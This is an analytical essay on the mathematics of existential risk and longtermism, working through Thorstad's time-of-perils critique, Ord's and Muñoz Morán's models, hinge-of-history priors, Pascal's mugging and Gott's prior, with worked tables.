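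In a passage that Sittler quotes, the philosopher Nick Beckstead says it would be overconfident to give humanity less than a 1% chance of surviving for a billion years. Sittler answers that humanity would have to survive ten million centuries. Even at a risk of one in a million per century, the chance of surviving them all is only about 1 in 22,000, so giving a very low probability isn't necessarily overconfident.

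That is a good answer if we know that the risk is constant, but we don't. *Extinction risk and longtermism* makes this objection to discounting the future at a fixed rate. The Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year. That rate is believable for the next century, but if it continued indefinitely, humanity would have less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting even 10,000 years. In Ord's model, it makes no difference if we are unsure which constant rate is correct, because a fractional cut in risk is worth fv at any rate, but with growth it matters a great deal. Someone who thinks 20% and 0.1% per century equally likely, and expects linear growth, should value the cut at about 500fv. That is about half the value for someone sure of 0.1%, and about a hundred times the value for someone sure of 20%.

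Doubt about whether a danger exists is different from a risk that recurs every century. A comment on *The discount rate is not zero* applies this distinction to the possibility that we live in a simulation that someone might switch off. More generally, suppose there is a one in ten chance that a danger is real, and that a real one would carry a 1% risk of killing everyone each century. The risk this century is 0.1%, but there is a 90% chance that the danger isn't real and will never kill anyone. A danger that certainly carries a 0.1% risk every century, by contrast, will almost surely kill everyone eventually.

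The same kind of doubt can reconcile the two estimates that seemed incompatible. *x-risk agnosticism* accepts that a constant risk is possible but recommends giving other models some credence too. Suppose we are 99.99% confident that the risk will stay at 0.1% per century, and assign the remaining 0.01% to the possibility that it will soon fall to almost zero and stay there for the next trillion years. We can then believe both that the risk this century is about 0.1% and that civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years.

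## When risk is high now and low later

According to the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a low level and stay there. If this is true, people alive today can be in serious danger and still have an enormous future to lose. Thorstad considers the hypothesis the best way to combine a high estimate of risk with the belief that reducing risk is astronomically valuable, although he doubts that the hypothesis is true. How much it adds to the value of reducing risk depends on how long the danger lasts and how low the risk falls afterwards.

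### A few dangerous centuries

Suppose that humanity faces n perilous centuries, counting this one, with a risk of r in each. If it survives them all, the risk drops to s per century and never rises again. Every century is worth v, as in Ord's model. *High risk, low reward* gives the value of removing a fraction f of this century's risk. Doing so raises the chance of surviving this century by fr. Humanity must then get through the other n − 1 perilous centuries, which it does with probability (1 − r)^(n−1). After them comes a future worth v(1 − s)/s, or about v/s when s is small. The main part of the value is therefore roughly

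f × r × (1 − r)^(n−1) × v/s

The perilous centuries add fv[1 − (1 − r)^n]. This is at most fv, the total value of the same action if risk were constant.

The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk when r is 20%. The column for a single perilous century and the bottom row are additions to Thorstad's figures.

| Later risk per century | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 50 |
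|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 27v | 3v | 0.1v |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 20,000v | 16,000v | 8,192v | 2,684v | 288v | 0.5v |

(One sentence in the paper gives 160 centuries for two perilous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1%. The formula gives 16, and so does the paper's own table.)

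Thorstad explains the effect of n by comparing two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. The first is in danger only for a weekend and will have a long and happy life afterwards, so it makes sense to do a great deal to survive the weekend. The second is in danger for a year, which makes their chance of surviving less than 1 in 10^35. Making the first day safer hardly changes that chance, so they would do better to enjoy the time they have.

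Reducing risk during a long time of perils is worth more if the protection lasts as long as the danger. If the perils last ten centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01%, removing a tenth of the risk in this century alone is worth 27v, while removing a tenth of it in all ten centuries is worth about 300v.

Whether a real programme is worth its cost can depend on the same assumptions. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological extinction by 1%. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, recalculated the cost assuming that total risk stays at 20% per century and that the programme helps only in this century. Even with Millett and Snyder-Beattie's highest estimate of the biological risk, each year of life saved would cost between $250 and $1,000. Thorstad's benchmark for the best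 global health charities is about $100. If total risk instead fell to 0.01% after this century, the cost would be between 13 and 50 cents according to the formula above.

### When more danger makes action more valuable

Thorstad concludes that a high estimate of risk generally lowers the value of reducing that risk. In a short time of perils, a high estimate can raise the value instead. He doesn't calculate where the effect changes direction, but we can find that point by applying simple calculus to his formula.

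The main term depends on r only through r(1 − r)^(n−1). The derivative of this expression, (1 − r)^(n−2)(1 − nr), is positive when r is below 1/n and negative when it is above, so the main term peaks at r = 1/n. A higher risk means more danger to remove now, but it also makes the remaining perilous centuries harder to survive, and beyond 1/n the second effect is larger.

The next table gives the value of the action as a multiple of fv, with a later risk of 0.01%.

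| Perilous centuries | r = 2% | r = 10% | r = 20% | r = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 196 | 900 | 1,600 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 167 | 388 | 269 | 11 |
| 50 | 75 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

If only this century is perilous, a higher risk always makes cutting it by a given fraction more valuable. With two perilous centuries, this is true up to a risk of 50% per century. If each perilous century carries Ord's estimated risk of one in six, a higher risk would still make the cut more valuable as long as there are fewer than six such centuries. Parfit and Sagan both spoke of a few centuries, so on their view pessimism about the present strengthens the case for action.

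This result concerns removing a given fraction of the risk. Removing δ percentage points is worth about δ(1 − r)^(n−1)v/s, which never increases with r and doesn't depend on r if only one century is perilous. So pessimism about risk makes reducing it more valuable only if the same effort removes more percentage points from a large risk than from a small one.

### How low the later risk must be

Even a risk of 0.01% per century would leave humanity with only about a 1 in 10^434 chance of lasting a billion years. At that risk, humanity could expect to last another 10,000 centuries, or a million years, which is an ordinary lifespan for a mammalian species. For an even chance of lasting a billion years, the risk would have to average about seven in a hundred million per century, roughly three million times lower than 20%.

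Thorstad uses this kind of arithmetic against an estimate by Nick Bostrom. Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for a billion years, which comes to 10^16 lives, and concluded that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. The calculation works only if the reduction applies to the total risk over all ten million centuries. Humanity would need to keep the risk in each century below about two in a million to have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving them all.

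The lowest later risk in Thorstad's table, 0.01%, is still too high for the futures that longtermists care most about, so the table understates what the hypothesis would be worth if they were right about it. But longtermists have to expect a level of safety without precedent in human history. Ord estimates the risk from all natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century, which is also 0.01%. Eliminating every man-made risk would therefore only bring the total down to the level in the third row of the first table. Reaching the level in the fourth row would also require protection from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural disasters.

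Risk must also stay low almost without interruption. Suppose the later risk is one in a million per century, except in one century out of every thousand, when it returns to 20%. Humanity could then expect to last about 5,000 more centuries instead of a million.

Muñoz Morán tested several patterns of risk together with several assumptions about how the value of a year grows. The table converts some of the results into time in the present world. The action again cuts a single year's risk by 0.01%. Risk starts at about 20% per century.

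| How value grows | Constant risk | One time of perils | Two times of perils | Gradually falling risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 53 minutes | 16 hours | 13 hours | 55 minutes |
| Linearly | 5 hours | 66 days | 54 days | 5 hours |
| Quadratically | 2 days | 36 years | 29 years | 2 days |
| Cubically | 25 days | 10,900 years | 8,820 years | 41 days |
| Steeply, up to a high ceiling | 36 years | 1,720 years | 1,400 years | 41 years |

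A time of perils makes the action about 18 times more valuable if value is constant, and about 160,000 times more valuable if value grows cubically. The multiplier is larger with growth because growth adds little when humanity is unlikely to live to see it. The larger figure therefore depends on both safety and growth, and someone who doubts either should expect much less.

The figures in the second column fit a later risk of about 0.01% per year, or 1% per century, the level Muñoz Morán uses in a worked example. Many believers in the time of perils would think that far too high. With a later risk of one in a million per century, the 16 hours in the top row would become about 18 years.

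Muñoz Morán calls a period of unusually high risk a great filter, and the time of perils is the case with only one. A second filter reduces the value of acting now by only about a fifth. We should expect this if the second filter has about a 20% chance of killing everyone, since four-fifths of the later future's expected value would remain. Ten such filters would leave about a tenth of it. The results for gradually falling risk are barely better than those for constant risk. They depend heavily on how fast the risk declines and where it stops, and Muñoz Morán warns that this case can be misleading.

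Extending protection also adds the most value while the danger lasts. With constant value and one time of perils, an action is worth about three days if its effect lasts five years and about 32 days if it lasts 50 years. Extending the effect to 500 years raises this to only 76 days, because the worst of the danger has passed by then.

### Reasons to expect risk to fall

The researcher Carl Shulman, quoted in EA Forum's *Time of perils*, thinks it quite likely that existential risk will approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters. Cheap detection and sterilisation would stop engineered diseases, and neutral countries could survive a nuclear winter. Local production would help societies recover from disruption, and settlements in space would survive a disaster on Earth. Shulman also expects advanced AI to help,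 since it could block dangerous AI and enforce bans on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

Thorstad examines three reasons to think that risk will fall and finds none of them strong enough. He expects later technology to be even more powerful.

**Greater caution.** Sagan thought humanity had become powerful without becoming wise, and Ord hopes civilisation will acquire virtues such as patience and unity as it matures. Thorstad asks how this would happen and how much it would help. Several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people. If one of them came to care about everyone, it would be acting for at most twenty times as many people, so he concludes that reducing risk would become at most twenty times as important to it. But cutting risk from 20% to 0.01% requires a 2,000-fold reduction. He also doubts that voters would accept a government much more patient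 than they are.

The twentyfold limit applies to how much a government cares, but the amount of risk it removes need not be proportional to how much it cares. A ban on a dangerous technology may be not quite worth enforcing for each country acting alone, but well worth enforcing if countries act together. In that case, a modest change in motives could eliminate most of the danger. But Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that the major dangers are like this, or that governments are about to become more united.

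In Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 economic model, people divide their work between producing goods and producing safety. Existential risk rises with the output of goods and falls with the output of safety. As people grow richer, another dollar of consumption adds less to their lives, while they have more to lose by dying, so they move more and more workers and scientists into safety. Risk first rises and then falls towards zero if the value of extra consumption drops quickly enough and consumption doesn't raise risk much faster than safety work lowers it. The fall is then fast enough to give humanity a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

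Thorstad counts this among the best arguments for the time of perils, but he objects that pessimists mostly fear new technology, such as AI and engineered diseases, rather than consumption. Both sectors in the model use technology, so results about consumption may not apply to it. Safety research can also be dangerous. A method for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it, and Ord thinks that developing one would be a mistake. The model also assumes that society divides its work in the best possible way. In practice, countries would rather leave global safety to others, and politicians think about the next election.

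The last objection seems the most serious. The asteroid example shows that safety research can backfire, but asteroids account for very little of the risk that worries pessimists. Countries also don't have to behave perfectly for risk to fall. Engineers have made aircraft and other machines much more reliable without an ideal society, because people were willing to pay for it. But engineers learned much of how to do this from crashes, and no one would survive an extinction to learn from it.

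**Settling other planets.** A disaster that destroys one planet need not affect another. Thorstad accepts this for natural disasters, but he doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop an AI able to take over Earth, or that people able to kill everyone on Earth with a disease couldn't send it to another planet. Greater distances would give more warning, but settling enough stars would take many millennia.

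In a comment on *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025), Arepo argues that once a civilisation has spread to several star systems and can keep spreading, the chance of losing all of it soon becomes negligible. If ten settlements each had an independent 20% risk per century, the chance of losing all ten in the same century would be about one in ten million. The risks must be independent, because a 1% risk of something that could reach every settlement would keep the total at 1% or more, however many settlements there were. If settlement takes fifty centuries, it adds almost nothing to the value of acting now at a risk of 20% per century, but at 2% it makes acting now worth 75fv (second table).

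**Help from advanced AI.** Many pessimists rely most on the argument that AI aligned with human goals could manage every other danger, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single benevolent system. *High risk, low reward* does not answer this argument, because it raises too many questions for one paper. *Extinction risk and longtermism* treats advanced AI partly as a danger that people pass through once, and suggests a 5 to 10% probability that AI, space settlement or an unforeseen development will secure humanity's long-term survival.

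In *Charting the precipice*, Bernard (2023) divides the case based on AI into 18 premises, including that risk is high now, that aligned AI would reduce it, that the future would be good and that its value should guide what we do. The most demanding premise is probably that AI can solve all other existential risks and keep them solved indefinitely. Bernard suggests that the probability that all 18 are true may be below 1%. Even if 18 independent premises were each 80% likely, the probability that all of them were true would be only 1.8%.

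But the premises are not independent, and Bernard acknowledges that some may be unnecessary. Six of the 18 also concern the danger before aligned AI arrives, which the formula already includes as r, so counting them again would penalise the hypothesis twice. The relevant probability for the model is the chance that risk falls *given* that humanity gets through the danger, which could be far higher than the chance that all 18 premises are true.

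### When we don't know the later risk

None of these arguments shows that risk will fall, but even a small chance that it falls very far can be enough to make the expected value large.

Suppose we are 99% confident that risk will stay at 20% per century forever, and give the remaining 1% to the possibility that it falls to one in a million after this century. The 99% contributes 0.99fv to the value of reducing risk now. The 1% contributes

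0.01 × f × 0.2 × v/0.000001 = 2,000fv

Nearly all the expected value comes from the possibility we think unlikely. The two possibilities would contribute equally only if the unlikely one had a probability of about 1 in 200,000.

The value of the future depends on 1/s, where s is the later risk, so we have to average 1/s rather than s. The lowest risks dominate that average. Averaging s would hide their effect, because the result is about 19.8%, which seems to leave almost no long-run future.

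Survival would also be evidence that the risk had fallen. After thirty centuries, people who had started with these probabilities should be about 87% sure that it had, since hardly any civilisation lasts that long at a risk of 20% per century. Their estimate of the risk would drop steadily even though the actual risk had not changed since the end of the first century.

The philosopher Richard Chappell argues in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high, whatever the other 99% implies, unless an equally large opposing possibility cancels it. He is criticizing Thorstad's treatment of the time of perils hypothesis. Thorstad (2022) called the hypothesis "probably false" in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, and called the arguments for it inconclusive in the later version of the paper. Either could be true of a hypothesis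 with a 10% probability. The online essayist Bentham's Bulldog similarly argues that if lasting safety has a 10% chance of being possible, and humanity has a 10% chance of reaching it if it is, reducing risk is only a hundred times less valuable than if safety were guaranteed.

Thorstad conceded in an online discussion that even a one in a million chance of a strong version of the hypothesis can give astronomical value on many assumptions. (In the example above it would add only 0.2fv, so the assumptions have to include growth or an even lower later risk.) But in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad (2025) objects to simply assigning such a probability. The version that produces huge values combines several claims: risk is 10 to 20% this century, it falls within a few centuries by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and it then stays low without exception for a million years or more. He says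 it isn't obvious that we should give this combination a probability near 1%, or even near 10^-5 or 10^-15. Anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes, such as a future in which everyone must listen to Christmas carols forever, and we should give most such scenarios almost no probability.

Chappell answered that the 1% was meant to illustrate how expected value works, and that the carol scenario is far less credible than the time of perils. The reply is fair, but it doesn't settle how large the probability is, and the result depends heavily on that. In the example, a probability of 1% gives 2,000fv, one in 100,000 gives 2fv, and 10^-15 gives practically nothing.

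The probability seems unlikely to be as low as 10^-15. A pessimist already believes that risk was low for most of human history and has recently risen steeply. It could now stay high, rise further, fluctuate or fall again. A fall isn't so much less plausible than the other paths that the odds against it should be a quadrillion to one, especially since several mechanisms might cause it. But this reasoning best supports a return to roughly the old level of risk. If that level is about 0.01%, a 1% chance of returning to it contributes only 20fv. A fall to one in a million needs a separate argument, because it would put total risk at a hundredth of Ord's estimate for natural risk alone.

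A commenter called mhendric points out that relying on this possibility adds an assumption to the case for reducing risk. The original case rested only on dangerous technology and a large future population, while the revised one also requires a technology that can remove almost every other danger. People who doubt that superintelligent AI is possible may not accept that. This objection is separate from the question of whether anyone should act on such small probabilities.

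### Whether survival leads to a vast future

Another objection is that preventing extinction in the next few decades may do little for the distant future, even if that future could be enormous. At worst, it would only delay extinction by a year, so that the last human dies in 2050 instead of 2049. The measurable effects of most good deeds fade within decades, and perhaps the effects of preventing extinction would too. Reducing near-term risk would then mostly replace very bad futures with slightly better ones, and hardly change the probability of an astronomically good one.

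Chappell finds it much more credible that avoiding extinction this century could secure a vast future. The model suggests that the disagreement is about how likely such a future was to begin with. Removing a tenth of a 20% risk raises the chance of surviving this century from 80% to 82%, a relative increase of one-fortieth. If later risks are unaffected, the chance of lasting a thousand centuries, or a million, rises by the same proportion. The absolute increase is negligible only if that chance was already tiny, as it is when risk stays at 20% per century.

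So the objection succeeds if the danger persists, or if the people an action saves are in a worse position than people who were never in danger. If a war is narrowly avoided this decade, it may still happen in the next. In that case the action has only delayed the war briefly, and f should be much smaller than it first appeared.

Even when risk does fall later, a related mistake, averaging risk across scenarios, can inflate the value of reducing it now. Suppose there is a 10% chance that civilisation is robust, with a risk of 2% this century and one in a million in each later century, and a 90% chance that it is fragile, with a risk of 22% in every century. Calculating the value of reducing this century's risk separately for each case gives a total of about 2,000fv. Combining the average risk this century, 20%, with the 10% chance of a long future gives 20,000fv. This is ten times too high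 because most of the present risk is in the fragile case, where civilisation is unlikely to last long even if it survives this century.

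## Whether a low prior cancels large stakes

A vast future makes it less likely that our century decides everything, but it also raises the stakes if ours does. Expected value is the probability multiplied by the stakes, so a low prior doesn't by itself mean that acting now isn't worthwhile. In the simplest case the two effects cancel exactly, much as the danger and the future did in Ord's model, and the size of the future doesn't change the expected value.

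### One decisive century among many

Suppose humanity could last N centuries, each worth v, and exactly one of them is decisive: what people do in it settles whether the rest of the future happens. If every century is equally likely to be the decisive one, the chance that it is ours is 1/N. If it is ours, the whole future is at stake, and that is worth Nv. Now take an act that raises the chance of the good outcome by δ if our century is decisive, and achieves nothing if it isn't. Its expected value is

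(1/N) × δ × Nv = δv

An improvement of one percentage point is therefore worth a hundredth of a century, or one year of civilisation at its present size. That is true whether humanity could last a thousand centuries or a trillion, so we don't need to know N.

A 1/N prior favours the sceptic. N here counts the centuries humanity *could* have, but on the corrected prior that Mogensen derives from SSA, the probability is very low only if the later centuries actually come to exist. The calculation shows what follows if we grant the low prior anyway.

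The assumption that only one century is decisive matters little. Suppose that ten of the N centuries, at random places in the sequence, each carry a 10% risk of extinction. Ours is now ten times as likely to be dangerous, but the later dangers shorten the future we would save. The chance that at least one of the ten kills everyone is 65%, and removing all of this century's risk, if it has any, is worth 0.65v. In general, the value is v multiplied by the total chance that one of these dangers ever ends humanity, so it can't exceed v. Ord's model is the case in which every century is dangerous, so it has the same limit.

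### Priors that fall more slowly or more quickly

The two effects cancel exactly only if the prior falls at the same rate as the future grows. Suppose that the prior is 1/N^a, where the exponent a measures how quickly it falls. Multiplying by Nv gives expected stakes of

N^(1−a) × v

If a is below 1, the stakes grow faster than the prior shrinks, so the largest futures dominate the calculation. If a is above 1, the prior shrinks faster, and very large futures contribute little. The two effects cancel only when a = 1, so that a future's size doesn't change its weight in the calculation.

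The exponent depends on how the chance of being decisive changes from one century to the next. The table shows four patterns, with centuries counted from the present so that ours is k = 1.

| Chance that century k is decisive | a | Prior for our century if N is a million | Expected stakes if N is a million | Expected stakes if N is a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion to 1/k | near 0 | 1 in 14 | 69,000v | 35 billion v |
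| Falls in proportion to 1/√k | 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 | 500v | 500,000v |
| Stays the same | 1 | 1 in a million | v | v |
| Rises in proportion to k | 2 | 1 in 500 billion | 0.000002v | 0.000000000002v |

Some arguments suggest that the chance of living at a pivotal time falls over time, and others that it rises. In the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, Ord argued that it should fall, because an early extinction, or an early event that permanently fixes humanity's values, prevents any later one. Carl Shulman added that later populations will probably be far larger, which leaves each person with a smaller share of the influence. MacAskill thinks that influence has risen so far, mainly because people have learned more about the consequences of their actions, and he expects them to keep learning. Ord and Shulman's reasons seem more likely to hold over very long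 periods, because extinction is permanent, while knowledge may stop growing or stop mattering much.

MacAskill also objected that a falling prior depends heavily on where one starts counting. This is true, and the starting point makes a large difference to the top row. If we start with the first humans, 2,000 centuries ago, and suppose that the decisive century still lies ahead, the prior for our century drops from 1 in 14 to about 1 in 12,000, and the expected stakes drop from 69,000v to 80v. But the expected stakes still grow with N, reaching 25 million v when N is a trillion, so the choice of starting point doesn't restore the cancellation.

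Someone unsure which pattern is right can't use only the middle one. If we are 99% confident that the chance stays the same and give 1% to the top row, the expected stakes for a trillion centuries are about 350 million v, nearly all from the 1%. Ord made a similar point about mixing priors. We should also test the candidate priors against the past. Ord conceded that a simple version of his own prior gives only about a 1 in 2,000 chance that humanity would have got this far without a decisive event. A prior that did so badly deserves less weight, which shrinks its contribution, but the total still grows with N for any fixed weight above zero.

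### What evidence adds

So far we have assumed no evidence about which century is decisive. A Bayes factor measures the strength of evidence by how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill uses a factor of 100 as an illustration. He supposes that people in the decisive century would certainly see apparent evidence that it was decisive, and that people in any other century would have a 1% chance of seeing equally good evidence. The 1% corresponds to one misleading century in the last 10,000 years. He considers this a conservative count, since the Reformation, the industrial revolution and the world wars might all have looked decisive to people living through them. By comparison, a randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance has a factor of about 3.

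Evidence with a factor of 100 multiplies the odds by 100. If the prior is 1/N, the probability that our century is decisive becomes

100/(N + 99)

and multiplying by the stakes gives

100Nv/(N + 99)

With a thousand centuries, the probability is 9% and the expected stakes are 91 centuries. With a million, the probability is 0.01% and the expected stakes are just under 100 centuries. With ten billion, the probability is one in 100 million, and the expected stakes are still about 100 centuries. The expected stakes in centuries can't exceed the Bayes factor, however large the future is.

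A hundred centuries is far less than the astronomical values longtermists often consider, but it could still justify a lot of spending. Suppose a billion-dollar programme shifts the outcome by one in a million if this century is decisive. The expected gain is 0.01 years of the present world, or about 80 million years of life, at $12.50 each. That is well under Thorstad's benchmark of about $100 for the best global health charities. Without the evidence, the same programme would cost $1,250 per year of life. So even if a low prior cancels the size of the future, whether the work is worth funding can depend on evidence about this century.

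The main alternative to acting now is to save, and MacAskill concludes that impartial altruists should generally invest their resources rather than try to do good immediately. Suppose that a fund has a 10% chance of disappearing each century, that it doesn't grow, and that its trustees would recognise the decisive century. On a uniform prior and with no evidence, saving is worth about nine times as much as acting now, because the fund could reach many later centuries. If the evidence favours our own century being the decisive one by 100 to 1, acting now is worth about eleven times as much as saving. Investment growth would make saving more valuable. However, one commenter on MacAskill's post knew of no reliable way to pass resources to future centuries, which would favour acting now even on weaker evidence.

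### Hanson's leverage penalty

The idea that a claim to great influence should start with a correspondingly low probability comes from a puzzle that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky posed in 2007 in *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars, says that our world is a computer simulation, and threatens to use powers from outside it to simulate and kill an unimaginable number of people unless you pay. You are almost certain that the stranger is lying, but the stranger can name a number so large that even a tiny chance that the threat is real outweighs five dollars.

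The common rule of giving simpler hypotheses higher priors doesn't solve the problem. In one version, each extra binary digit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability. But a very short description can specify a number far greater than the number of atoms in the visible universe, so the size of the threat grows much faster than its probability falls.

In a comment on the post, the economist Robin Hanson suggested that the fate of a great many people in danger probably depends little on what any one stranger claims to control. Yudkowsky thought this might work because the people in an enormous population can't all have sole control over one another's lives, so very few of them can decide what happens to the rest. His *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) calls the resulting reduction in probability a leverage penalty. Even if ten people can share control of an outcome, and ten such outcomes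 can each largely settle a person's fate, someone picked at random from X people has at most a 100/X chance of deciding the fate of all X. Multiplying that chance by X lives gives at most 100 lives, however large X is, so the low probability cancels the large stakes as it did in the earlier argument about centuries.

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* explains that, in general, if the probability falls more slowly than the promised reward grows, a mugger can always win by promising more. If it falls at the same rate or faster, a bigger promise never helps. The essay favors the same rate, because otherwise the mugger could exploit us by dividing one large offer into many small ones. Someone who would refuse a single demand for $20 might agree to 2,000 demands for a penny each, for the same total. This is a reason to judge offers consistently, but it isn't evidence that decisive centuries are equally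 likely to come early or late.

People who apply the penalty crudely become impossible to persuade. The "muggle" of Yudkowsky's title refuses to pay even after the stranger tears open the sky, because no evidence a human brain can take in would overcome so small a prior. The muggle also rejects a colleague's simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy, because they imply that we could have unimaginably many descendants, whom people now on Earth could affect by surviving or dying out.

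Yudkowsky doesn't think our actual position is like this. He supposes, very roughly, that the reachable universe could support 10^80 centuries of life. About 10^11 humans have ever lived, for at most a century or so each, and he puts the prior probability of being one of the few who could decide the fate of all the rest at around 10^-68. That is about as improbable as a particular sequence of 226 coin tosses, yet anyone who watches the tosses can come to believe that such a sequence occurred. He thinks looking around a room gives us more than enough evidence that we are early humans and not some of the later beings.

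On these figures, nearly all the improbability comes from being an early human. Belonging to a group of 10,000 people whose work on existential risk turns out to matter adds a further factor of only ten million. Someone who rejects their membership in this group as too improbable should, by the same reasoning, have even more trouble believing that they live on Earth in the twenty-first century. Looking around a room can show that we live early, but Yudkowsky's argument also depends on early people deciding what happens to everyone later, which looking around can't show.

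### Objections to the penalty

Yudkowsky himself was uneasy about how the penalty treats evidence. Suppose the stranger opens the sky, and this is a billion times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The expected number of lives saved by paying rises to about a billion, and it would be the same if the stranger had named a vastly larger number. The importance of paying is therefore proportional to the strength of the evidence alone. You would hand over the money while still thinking it almost infinitely unlikely to do any good.

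He thought a sensible person would instead suspect that they had set the original probability too low. A well-calibrated person who gives something a probability of 10^-100 should hardly ever meet evidence of ten billion to one in its favour. When they do, they should re-examine both the evidence and the prior.

The same oddity affects the calculation about centuries. Suppose astronomers discovered that stars would go on shining a thousand times longer than we thought. The stakes would rise a thousandfold and, with a uniform prior, the probability that our century is decisive would fall a thousandfold, although we would have learned nothing about nuclear weapons or pathogens. This seems a good reason to doubt the uniform prior. If we had strong evidence that a particular pathogen could kill everyone this decade, we should probably conclude that dangerous centuries aren't distributed at random.

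The penalty also depends on the number of people at stake, but things other than people can have value. In the discussion of *Pascal's Mugging*, one commenter imagined that the mugger threatens a single giant mind whose death would matter as much as the deaths of all those humans. Another replaced the people with pigs on a huge factory farm. If our reference class includes only humans, adding pigs makes the threat worse without making it less likely that we are the ones deciding.

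This objection matters for the long-run future even without giant minds or pigs. If future lives are a thousand times better than ours, the stakes are a thousand times larger, but the penalty is the same because the number of people is the same. Whether we count centuries or people can matter even more. Suppose the future lasts a million centuries, nearly all with a million times our population. If we count centuries, the prior is one in a million and the stakes are about a trillion v, so the expected stakes are about a million v. If we count people, the present population is about a trillionth of the total, so the expected stakes are only about v. Ord and MacAskill both favour counting people, or the years they live. That makes the cancellation more complete, though it still leaves out the quality of the lives.

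*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that a prior of 1/X would make it absurdly improbable that humanity can do anything about global warming, since any solution would affect billions or trillions of later people. This is a good objection to the crude version of the penalty, but a weak one to Hanson's version, which compares the number of people affected with the number deciding. If 8 billion people make a choice that affects a trillion, 125 people are affected for each person deciding, so the penalty is closer to 1 in 125 than one in a trillion.

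The essay also notes that if there are infinitely many people, everyone could affect X others, and the argument from counting fails. Yudkowsky's version assumes a finite number of people. Even then, the penalty makes the expected stakes equal for every size of future, and if there is no largest size, their sum is infinite. Yudkowsky therefore combined the penalty with the older rule that favours simple hypotheses.

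### Ord's infinite future

Ord reached an infinite total of the same kind in his exchange with MacAskill, and regarded it as an answer to the sceptic. A commenter had objected that, on Ord's prior, we are likely to be highly influential only if the future is short. The commenter added that the chance is still tiny if the future is long, so the argument doesn't seem to justify work on existential risk. Ord replied that he used to share this intuition but had changed his mind because of the algebra.

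His algebra starts from Gott's prior, which gives a 1/k chance that the total number of people ever born will exceed k times the number born so far. The table shows how much each range of totals adds to the expected total, as a multiple of the number born so far.

| Total number of people, as a multiple of those born so far | Probability | Amount added to the expected total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 90% | 2.3 |
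| 10 to 100 | 9% | 2.3 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.9% | 2.3 |
| 1 trillion to 10 trillion | 9 in 10 trillion | 2.3 |

The expected total is infinite because the rows go on forever. Ord found it striking that an assumption which makes us so ordinary also implies an infinite expected future.

The result is fragile, as Ord acknowledged. If there can't be more than 10^100 people, the expected total is only about 20 trillion, or 200 times the number born so far. About 10^11 people have been born, which leaves 89 tenfold steps before the limit, and each step adds about 2.3 times the number born so far to the expected total. A limit of 10^24, MacAskill's figure for a modest settlement of the galaxy, reduces the multiple from 200 to 30. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of at least 10^24 expected people is about fifty billion times larger than 20 trillion, so this prior gives it no support unless the number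 of possible people is practically unlimited.

The commenter compared the sum to the St Petersburg paradox, in which a game pays 2^k dollars with probability 1/2^k for each positive whole number k. Every possible prize adds one dollar to the expected winnings, so they are infinite. If the prizes are 1.99^k dollars instead, the expected winnings are only $199. Gott's prior is just as sensitive to small changes. If the chance of exceeding k times the present total is 1/k^1.01 instead of 1/k, the expected total drops from infinity to 101 times the number born so far.

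The commenter's original point is also consistent with the algebra, because a large expected population isn't the same as a large expected influence. (Ord granted that his claim was a different one.) Suppose that in a future k times as large as the past, our chance of deciding everything is 1/k. With this extra factor, each row of the table contributes a tenth as much as the one before. The expected stakes then equal only the number of people born so far, and 90% of that comes from the first row. If our chance of being decisive is instead 10% whatever the size of the future, the expected stakes are a tenth of the expected population, which is 2 trillion people with the limit of 10^100, or infinitely many without one. The expected stakes therefore depend on how quickly our influence shrinks as the future grows, which Gott's prior doesn't specify.

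Twenty trillion is still a large expected population. If preventing a catastrophe would secure it, lowering the chance of that catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth 200 billion lives. The infinite version is less useful because even a tiny chance of affecting an infinite total has infinite expected value, so we could no longer tell a good plan from a bad one.

### A credence of one in a thousand

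MacAskill's case for longtermism doesn't depend on our living at the hinge of history. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he says that someone could give that hypothesis a probability of only 0.1% and still reasonably think the long-run future should determine what we do, because so much would be at stake if the hypothesis were true. He adds that people can have lasting effects without living at the most influential time, and that they could also save for a more influential one.

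The arithmetic supports him if the 0.1% is independent of the size of the future. With a million centuries at stake, the expected stakes are 1,000 centuries, and shifting the outcome by one in a million is worth about five weeks of the present world. With ten billion centuries at stake, the same shift is worth 1,000 years.

If every century is equally likely to be the decisive one, the probability that it is ours falls as the number of possible centuries grows. With 100,000 centuries, the prior is 1 in 100,000, and evidence favoring our century by 100 to 1 raises it to about 0.1%. With ten billion centuries, the same evidence raises the probability to only one in 100 million, and reaching 0.1% would take evidence of about ten million to one. So anyone who assigns 0.1% for a future that large must have unusually strong evidence, or must think that early centuries are more likely than later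 ones to be decisive.

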